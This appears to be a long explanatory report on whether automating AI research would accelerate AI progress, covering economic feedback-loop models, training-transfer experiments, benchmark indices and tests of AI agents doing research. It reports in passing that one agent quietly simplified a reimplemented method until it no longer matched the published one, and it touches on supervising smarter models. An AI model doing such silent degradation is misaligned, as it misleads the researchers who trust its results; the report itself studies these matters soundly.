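The analysis so far concerns only the ability to improve AI algorithms. A system could become very good at that and still be mediocre at drafting a merger agreement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. The condition for accelerating algorithmic progress therefore stays the same, except that narrow capability replaces C. Broad capability doesn't appear in it.

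Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how much algorithmic progress improves it, and on whether that effect changes over time. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises broad capability by 0.5%. If that figure stays constant, broad capability will accelerate whenever algorithmic efficiency does. The same would be true if the figure were always 0.1%, but the gains would be small for a long time. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise broad capability by only 26%.

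The superelasticity measures the change in this figure. It is the percentage by which the pass-through rises or falls when algorithms become 1% more efficient. For broad capability to accelerate, the condition becomes

total elasticity for algorithms + superelasticity > 1

Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.4. Each time algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, its growth rate rises by about 0.2%, but the pass-through to broad capability falls by 0.4%. The growth rate of broad capability therefore falls by about 0.2%, so AI improves at ordinary work more and more slowly even as AI research speeds up.

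The pass-through might fall because other kinds of work need data that better algorithms can't supply, such as election results. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so it is quite possible that AI will surpass people at improving algorithms while still lagging behind them at other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

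They also describe the clean split as a strong simplification. An acceleration would probably extend to mathematics, software and other easily checked work, some of it very valuable. The research might also produce a method for learning from very few examples, as supporters of automated AI research hope, and the pass-through could then rise. Without such an advance, the third route could fully automate AI research and still leave AI well short of general capability.

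### Why an acceleration might be temporary

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that both use computing power. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

With both efficiencies at 1, each process uses one unit of compute. The total is two units, so A is 0.5. If AI can improve only the second process, raising A₂ to 10 cuts that process's compute to a tenth of a unit and the total to 1.1 units, so A rises to 0.91. When A₂ reaches 100, A is 0.99. No rise in A₂ can take A above 1, because the first process still uses a whole unit. The 100-day project works the same way, except that a tenth of the original work is left over there instead of half.

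The first tenfold improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 82%. This makes models more capable, which helps them improve the second process further, and for a while the loop may be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the next tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by only 9%, and the one after that by less than 1%. The acceleration ends because further improvements to the second process have less and less effect on the models. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It would be hard to tell the start of a growth spurt from the start of a lasting acceleration by watching only overall efficiency.

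A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room to improve. A kernel, for example, is a low-level program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

On general grounds, the same economists expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new network architectures, where checking takes more. In Cunningham and Shetty's similar "apple-picking" model, AI agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find.

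However, the gains from one spurt can make later improvements more effective. Suppose A₂ has reached 100 and researchers then raise A₁ from 1 to 10. Overall efficiency rises from 0.99 to 9.1, which would have been impossible if A₂ had stayed at 1. Progress might therefore come in spurts, as people or better AI remove one bottleneck after another. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a similar S-shaped pattern, in which a new method develops slowly, supports rapid progress as its use spreads, and then yields less until another method takes over.

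Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also distinguishes the speed of progress from the amount of work it requires. Progress can accelerate in calendar time even if each comparable improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work grows quickly enough. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reported 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. People and AI agents are producing much more code, but this doesn't show that each improvement to AI now takes less work. Under Sunehag's criterion, recursive self-improvement requires each system to help build a successor that can make comparable improvements more efficiently.

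### Revenue and computing power

The core feedback loop holds computing power fixed, but AI companies can spend revenue from better models on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological ones. AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more research and computing power, which produce better AI. Research in one field can also help another, as when AI helps design the chips that run it. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop could.

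Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework for their own economic loop. In the invented example with a total of 0.8, the direct effect of better algorithms was 0.4 and the core loop added 0.4. The direct effect left a gap of 0.6 to the threshold, and the core loop filled 0.67 of that gap. In the extended model, the economic loops can fill the rest:

| Loop | Invented assumptions | Share of the gap filled |
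|---|---|---|
| Core loop | As in the earlier example | 0.67 |
| Revenue pays for training compute | 1% more capability brings in 0.3% more revenue; 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.8% | 0.24 |
| Revenue pays for research compute | 1% more research compute raises yearly algorithmic improvement by 0.3% | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.03 |

The total is now just above 1, so progress would accelerate, even though the core loop is too weak to sustain that acceleration by itself. The calculation also requires computing power to build up in proportion to revenue.

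Revenue here can mean one company's income or a whole economy's output. The company-level loop is already running, and investors speed it up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. One company can buy more chips without much effect on the price, but all companies together probably can't. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the algorithmic one.

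Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* separates the feedback loops into software, chip technology and chip production. It puts the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, 65% and 80% respectively. These figures are judgments, not measurements, but their order makes sense because chip production can grow by copying existing factories, while research has to find something new.

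The economic loop also connects automated AI research with the slower route of automating one expert task after another. Revenue from a model that prepares tax returns can pay for experiments, even though the model doesn't help anyone design a better training algorithm. In the split between narrow and broad capabilities, the broad ones raise output. Accelerating only the narrow ones would therefore bring in much less money for computing power, unless investors paid for it in advance.

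### Assumptions behind the models

Davidson and colleagues' basic model combines tasks in the Cobb-Douglas form, which works like the geometric mean. More AI work can therefore always make up for a shortage of human work, although it takes increasingly large amounts. This is a large part of why, with their parameter values, automating only 13% of tasks across the economy would be enough for explosive growth. If tasks are more complementary, adding AI workers has less and less effect because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call this "endogenous dampening".

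Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that AI can overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. In the 100-day project, if the human part fell from 10 days to 5 and then to 2.5, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to twentyfold and then to fortyfold. Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. Most of these models can't be used to predict this, because the economists choose the pace of automation as an input.

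The standard models also place no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If λ is 0.5, going from 100 researchers to 200 produces 41% more improvement, and so does going from 100 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Its author still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

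Many weak researchers may not add up to a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the benchmark model implies otherwise: enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT model. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like having more automated researchers. It can speed up the tasks AI can already do, but people will still have to do the rest.

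## Experiments on whether trained skills carry over to other tasks

The economic models take the effect of narrow gains on broad capability as an input. Training experiments can show whether training a model on one kind of work improves its performance on another, though they can't measure this effect for the whole economy. Researchers train a model on a single domain, such as mathematics, and test it on others, such as law, before and after the training. Apart from chance, any difference in the scores comes from the training.

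When a model improves on a task it wasn't trained on, it is hard to tell what it learned. It may do better at law because it now reasons more carefully, or only because it now puts its answer where the grader looks for it. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, point out that much of the published evidence for transfer comes from closely related tasks, such as shopping on Amazon and shopping on eBay. Testing whether training on shopping improves mathematics is more informative about general capability.

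### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized open-weight model, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct step-by-step solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). Another wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right (reinforcement learning). The table gives their scores in percent.

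| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

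Both copies of the model became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also gained 11 points in programming, although its training included no programming tasks. The copy trained by imitation lost 8 points in programming and 27 in following instructions.

This is probably because imitation changes more of the model than necessary. The imitator learns to reproduce another model's text, including habits of wording unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own attempts more likely. Huan and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed it least. They also found the same pattern in more than 20 released models, although those models differed in other ways.

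Planning scores rose from 10.7 to more than 65 under both methods, but mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught either copy that much about planning. The starting model had been pretrained but hadn't yet learned to behave like an assistant, so it may have had the ability to answer many of these questions but failed them because it didn't give a clear answer. Learning to answer clearly could also explain some of the gains in science and programming.

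Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open-weight models trained with reinforcement learning against the same models before that training. On average, the training raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere.

Individual models varied widely around those averages. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same project gained about 25 points both inside and outside its domain. Because the developers of the 18 models had used different data and methods, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, programming, or questions that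 need specialist knowledge.

Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average score on other tasks by 1.8. Programming scores rose, however, and the losses came from the knowledge questions, on subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues think training in either mathematics or programming helps with the other because both proceed by strict logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing scattered and ambiguous evidence.

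Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B. Mathematics improved by 6.5 points and the other domains by 1.4. The first model had got worse in the untrained domains, so the choice of starting model matters a great deal for transfer. Hu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter much, but they emphasise the gap between trained and untrained domains, which was about 5 points in both cases.

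Hu and colleagues' oddest result is that training a model on knowledge questions made it better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions. They suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes strictly structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that almost any training improves these models' mathematics.

### Learning a skill or bringing it out

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in separate runs, each using 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training came from another domain. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output hardly rose unless the model had trained on the same kind of task.

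Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining. The internet contains a lot of mathematics and code, so the model already has abilities in both that it doesn't use reliably, and almost any practice at reasoning brings them out. They cite experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Such a gain looks like transfer in a table of results, but the model didn't learn the skill from the other task.

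To tell the two apart, researchers can give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only makes a model more reliable, the untrained model should catch up when it gets enough tries. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model did catch up on competition mathematics, at 64 attempts. But on "zebra puzzles", in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, a model trained on all six domains could solve puzzles that the untrained one couldn't. The larger model also stayed ahead of its untrained version in mathematics at every number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues warn that these results shift with the settings used to generate answers.

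If most transfer draws on what a model already learned in pretraining, it will be strongest in fields that people have written about at length. It will help least with the small local tasks that Patel thinks fill most jobs, because little has been written about them.

Training on harder problems doesn't necessarily carry over better to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on a selection of harder mathematics problems instead of the full range, its score on competition mathematics rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming exercises, fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

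A model trained on all six domains at once did about as well in each as a model trained only on that one, and sometimes better. One model can therefore accumulate several skills without their interfering with each other. It is unclear whether the mixture also helps in other domains, which would be evidence of transfer. Cheng and colleagues tested their final models on two benchmarks outside the six domains. At 7 billion parameters, the mixed model scored 35.8 and 18.6, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 of a rival trained mainly on science and mathematics. At 32 billion parameters, it was compared with two rivals trained on mathematics. It tied with the better of them on one benchmark and beat both by about 6 points on the other.

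### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

Doing a job differs from answering exam questions because an agent may have to take dozens of actions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simulated settings: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a Minecraft-like crafting game and a simple grid world. They trained each agent in one setting and tested it in all five.

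In the setting where it trained, the average agent improved by about 51 points with the smaller model and 41 with the larger. In the other settings, it improved by 3.3 and 3.4 points, so training did transfer, but the gains were less than a tenth as large.

The individual cases vary a lot. The larger model's score in the shop rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after it trained only on the search engine. The untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box, whereas the trained one had learned to pick out the important details and search for those. Training in the grid world cut the larger model's shop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the grid world listing the available actions at every turn, which led the agent to rely on a list that the shop doesn't provide. This can't be the full explanation, because the same training nearly doubled the smaller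 model's shop score, from 15.3 to 28.4.

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one setting after another. An agent trained in the shop and then in the crafting game scored 82.5 on the crafting game, compared with 80.9 for an agent that started there, and its shop score barely changed. Over longer sequences, agents forgot some of what they had learned in the household and search settings. For a company that wants to add skills one at a time, forgetting is a smaller problem than how little each skill helps with the next.

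Which training will carry over isn't obvious in advance. Liu and colleagues at Meta used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to train agents on either Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, or simulated household chores. Sokoban prepared the agent better for tests in a simulated science laboratory, even though the laboratory is much more like the household, since in both the agent opens containers and moves objects around rooms.

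Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to sift through during training and how much planning the tasks take. Four settings are too few to establish this from a correlation, but they also changed the amount of information directly. When they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, its performance in other settings consistently improved. This is much stronger evidence, and the method adds almost no overhead to training. Having the agent reason step by step during training also helped in unfamiliar settings, even when it made no difference in the familiar one.

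Part of the benefit in these experiments was a smaller drop in scores. In preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues saw scores in unfamiliar settings fall as training continued.

### From office work to software

The most encouraging results come from larger models and more realistic work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 actions. None of the tasks was software engineering.

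The model nevertheless got better at software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which involves fixing problems in real software projects. That is about 42 more of the 731 problems. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. For comparison, its score on office tasks held back from training rose from 10% to 27.5%.

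The records of the model's work suggest how this happened. It ran a formal test of its code in 37.5% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts before training and 73.3% afterwards. It also wrote much less code, adding an average of 112 lines instead of 416. There was a similar change outside programming. When asked for the rate at which clicks led to store views, the untrained model divided the figures the wrong way round and reported rates above 100%, while the trained model worked out the order of events first. Supporters of transfer hope that models will pick up habits like checking their work.

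This evidence is limited. Mehta and colleagues did only one training run and claim no statistical significance. They work for Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind. Some of the office tasks involved the command line, so the two kinds of work shared some tools. Before the reinforcement learning, the model also learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. This could have passed on Kimi's general working habits, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two training stages. An earlier experiment from the same company, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also found that skills carried over. A model trained in a simulated customer-support business improved on tasks as different as managing servers and grading coursework.

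A later Surge AI experiment avoids the problem of imitation by using reinforcement learning alone. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. These all tested programming or command-line work, so they were similar to the training tasks, but some of their tasks were much longer than any in the training. On SWE-Marathon, where a model may spend hours building a complete system, it went from solving 1 task in 20 to solving 5 in 20.

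The untrained model had usually come close to succeeding. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and it failed because it had missed a requirement or checked its work badly. The training rewarded the model for the share of requirements it met, but gave nothing if it broke a part of the project that already worked. After training, the model was more likely to complete its tasks. In one task, it had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor, made its own test files and checked that they decompressed correctly. No training task had involved compression. Mehta and colleagues picked such examples from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so the examples show what the model can do but not how often.

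A habit of checking carries over only to tasks where there is something to check against. A model can check whether files came back intact, but there is no such test for whether a legal argument will persuade a particular judge, so a model that has learned to look for a test may not find one.

### Why the results differ

The training method has the clearest support of the possible explanations, because Huan and colleagues changed it while keeping the starting model and the problems the same. Imitating another model's solutions damaged unrelated skills, but reinforcement learning didn't. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer, though. Hu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues also used it, and some of their models got worse at untrained tasks.

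The starting model explains some of the remaining differences in results. The same mathematics training hurt one small model's performance on other tasks and improved another's, and Cheng and colleagues found the widest gains in fields that pretraining covers well. Training on many domains clearly helps with those domains, but few experiments have tested whether it helps with domains outside the mixture, and their results were mixed. The Surge AI experiments combined larger models, longer tasks and, in the office study, many kinds of work, so their success can't be attributed to any one of these.

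Frontier developers have larger models and far more training tasks than these studies used, so transfer may be stronger at their scale. They could check by leaving one occupation out of a training run, testing the model on that occupation's tasks, and publishing the result.

### One score for many tests

Benchmark results are less direct evidence. If capability is general, a model that beats another at programming should usually beat it at science and office work too. This generally happens, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise a model's capability in one number.

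Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how the index works. They give each model a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D), it scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The scale has no natural zero, so they set it at the difficulty of one old benchmark. Epoch AI rescales the published index to make it easier to read.

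The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability, so a good ranking of models doesn't prove that capability is one thing. Two models with the same index can be good at different tasks. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies had focused on different skills.

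*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether a single number can summarize a model's capability, using 96 versions of recent models scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single weighted sum of the 12 scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation between models. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use did not form a separate group. They would have if practical work required an ability that exam-style questions don't measure.

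Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the leading common factor, which makes it harder to interpret the factor as general capability. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That share is still large, and the adjustment also removed some real progress. Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the other 11. Several factors predicted the missing scores slightly better than one factor did, at least with the statistical methods that worked best, so a single factor leaves out some real information about performance.

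Even a perfect correlation between scores on different tasks wouldn't show that skills transfer. For example, a company might release three models and, before each one, buy more training exercises in both programming and contract law. Even if practice in one subject had no effect on the other, the models might score 40, 60 and 80 in programming and 30, 50 and 70 in contract law. These scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation in them. If the company then spent its entire budget on programming exercises, the next model might score 95 in programming but still 70 in contract law, and anyone who had used the index to predict its legal skills would be wrong.

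AI developers train on nearly everything at once and keep improving pretraining, so the common factor could come from the accumulation of separately trained skills, from better pretraining or from transfer between skills. Which of these it is matters if a company concentrates on automating AI research. The company would then be training a few skills instead of all of them, and past correlations would be a poor guide to how much the others would improve.

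### A test with unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an attempt to provide tasks that no developer could have trained on. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation, the best AI model scored 0.50% at release, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every developer's model.

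On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second setup (the program that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). This setup used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps from earlier in a long session. The 37-point difference therefore came from the surrounding program, not from further training of the model.

Which score better measures generality depends on what those features do. If they help with any long task, it's reasonable to count them as part of the system, much as we'd let an accountant take notes when testing her, and 62.7% understates what GPT-6 Astra can do. If someone tuned them to games like these, that person would have done some of the adapting that the test is meant to measure. Running the unchanged setup on quite different unfamiliar tasks would help show which is the case. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare developers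 and says it isn't claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

Either score makes it hard to argue that current models can only repeat what they practised. But the games may have been less unfamiliar in September than in March. Developers can't see the hidden games, but they know what kind to expect and can build thousands of similar ones for training. A test of how well models handle unfamiliar tasks therefore becomes less accurate after its release. Training on similar tasks can be very effective. When Xi and colleagues trained a model only on the easy tasks in their simulated shop, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Cheng and colleagues had already used puzzles from earlier versions of the ARC test for training.

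The games also give quick and plentiful feedback, because a player immediately sees what each move does. Much expert work is also unfamiliar but lacks this kind of feedback. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, the models could not immediately see whether their designs were any good.

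## Controlled tests of AI doing research

Most tests of AI at research work give an agent only part of a project. In the narrowest tests, people have already chosen the problem and written a program that scores each attempt, so the agent only has to raise the score. In the broadest, the agent gets a question, a budget and a deadline, and has to write a paper.

Automated AI research could lead to general capability only if agents can do most of the broadest kind of work. Otherwise, the part of each project that people still do will limit progress, as the last 10 days do in the 100-day project.

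### Optimising a given metric

Narrow tests are the oldest and most common. RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems that both agents and human experts attempt under time limits. MLE-Bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts predictive modelling contests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic scoring makes such tests objective and cheap to repeat, but limits them to work where success can be defined in advance.

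Agents have also improved programs that experts had already worked on. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects examples. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on a program that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but that they weren't ground-breaking research yet.

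The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible, offers a comparison between improvements by people and by AI. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Muon, one human contributor's new method for updating the model's parameters, cut it by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the changes credited to AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by combining two operations on the chip. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems because Muon came early, when there was more time to save. But Muon was also a new idea, whereas the AI systems used familiar techniques that would speed up many programs.

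### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty explain this pattern with a tree. A robot helps you pick apples. It is cheap and quick, but it can reach only the lower branches, while you can reach all of them. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and the low ones are whichever improvements an agent is able to find. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

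where λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. Agents appear only in the first term, so no amount of spending on them affects the high apples.

Suppose half of the apples are within the agent's reach, and a dollar spent on the agent finds them ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people (r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1, with spending in thousands of dollars). The table gives the share of all apples picked.

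| Budget | People alone | Agent alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| $7,000 | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| $14,000 | 75% | 50% | 83% |

At $1,000 the agent looks more than three times as good as a person, and at $7,000 they tie. Another $7,000 spent on people gets half of what is left, while the same amount spent on the agent gets almost nothing, so two runs of the agent don't replace two people. Someone who compared them only at $7,000 might miss this and conclude that the agent can replace $7,000 worth of human labour. The best plan is to spend the first $2,200 on the agent and everything after that on people.

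This is why early success overstates how much labour agents replace. A company that tries agents on its algorithms for the first time will see a burst of improvements, but will be disappointed if it expects that pace to continue. In Cunningham and Shetty's account, a better model then comes out and produces another burst by finding improvements that the previous model couldn't. Each burst could lead to a larger one if its improvements made the next model capable enough to find even more, which depends on how many easy improvements remain.

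The model leaves out the easy improvements that people's new ideas probably create for agents. A method like Muon, for example, has settings that an agent can tune. Cunningham and Shetty also have no firm figure for the agents' reach as of March 2026. From a loose reading of the evidence, they put it at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

### The expenditure horizon

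In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. In an invented example, it is about $7,000. The budget includes salaries, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments, so the measure can compare a cheap agent that wastes many experiments with an expensive person who wastes few.

METR tested its new metric on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. Two of the most active contributors estimated how long their improvements had taken, and Opus 4.6 separately estimated the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% of speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about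 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project in principle, though he found most of them unoriginal. METR stresses that the cost of human work is very uncertain. The result also depends on the project's starting point. By the spring, four records already included credits for help from AI systems, and under the apple-picking model, any improvements earlier agents had made would shorten the horizon METR measured for later ones.

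Newer results look much better for the agents. *TasteVal* (October 2026) measures how well AI systems choose and run experiments compared with human experts. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people at lower cost. The expenditure horizon was undefined because the human and AI performance curves never crossed within the budgets tested. The human experts' results varied widely, and there was no clear evidence that they would have overtaken the models with more computing time.

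The change from a $3,300 limit in July to no limit in October doesn't give a rate of progress, because both the model and the tasks changed. METR estimates that people had put well over a thousand hours of work into the speedrun before the agents started, while *TasteVal* scores begin at a naive baseline, which probably leaves more easy improvements to find. Running Opus 5.5 from METR's starting point would show whether the model or the tasks explain the difference.

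*Infrathon* (2026) offers some evidence on whether agents keep making progress when given more time. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 six tasks in speeding up the software that AI runs on, and compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total computing time. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. On single operators, the basic calculations from which models are built, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. Agents working on larger problems therefore seem to build on their own earlier results, at least with this much computing time. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three.

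### Reproducing a published study

Reproducing a paper covers more of a research project than raising a score does, because the agent has to understand somebody else's method and get all of it working. Tests vary in how much help agents get. CORE-Bench (2024) provides the original code and data, so agents mostly have to install software, run it and find the right numbers in the output. Kirgis and colleagues say their other research found that agents reproduce published work far better than they could two years ago.

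Rebuilding a method without its code leaves more room for error. In Trehan and Chopra (2026), *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which used models from 2025, an agent had to rebuild a system called Dreamer to compare a new idea with it. The agent made a mistake, then simplified the program step by step instead of finding the mistake. The resulting program may run without errors, but it no longer implements the published method. This is worse than an obvious crash, because a new idea can look better than it is when compared with a broken version of the old one.

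The more recent agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had far less trouble with engineering, so Trehan and Chopra's example may no longer reflect what models can do. But even perfect reproduction would not test the start of a research project, because somebody else has already found a question worth asking and a method that answers it.

### Improving a model

In the next group of tests, the agents propose their own training methods, but people still decide what counts as an improvement.

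The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April. The problem was to train a strong model using answers from a much weaker one. The weak model gets many of the answers wrong, so a strong model that copied it faithfully would end up just as bad. Ideally the strong model works out what the weak one was trying to teach and does better. The researchers used this as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are, and scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

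(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

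The gap between Claude's 97% and the people's 23% is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how much better Claude is at research. The people were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones, started with the people's code, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The two people also spent only a week on the problem, so the result mostly shows that a large amount of inexpensive automated search can beat a small amount of tuning by people, whose time is more expensive. That is still useful, and Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste.

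The agents had developed their methods on questions about which of two chat replies people would prefer. When the researchers applied the best method to new subjects, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. Another method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in programming.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's announcement says that the trial used the agents' most effective method. The technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says that it used a method that had recovered 78%, and that the gain on Sonnet 4 was half a point. If the report is right, this trial didn't test the 97% method. Wen and colleagues suspect that they got too little information from the larger model by asking it only to pick A or B. They also say that the agents'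 ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. The trial tested only one idea, once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

#### Ten ways for a model to misbehave

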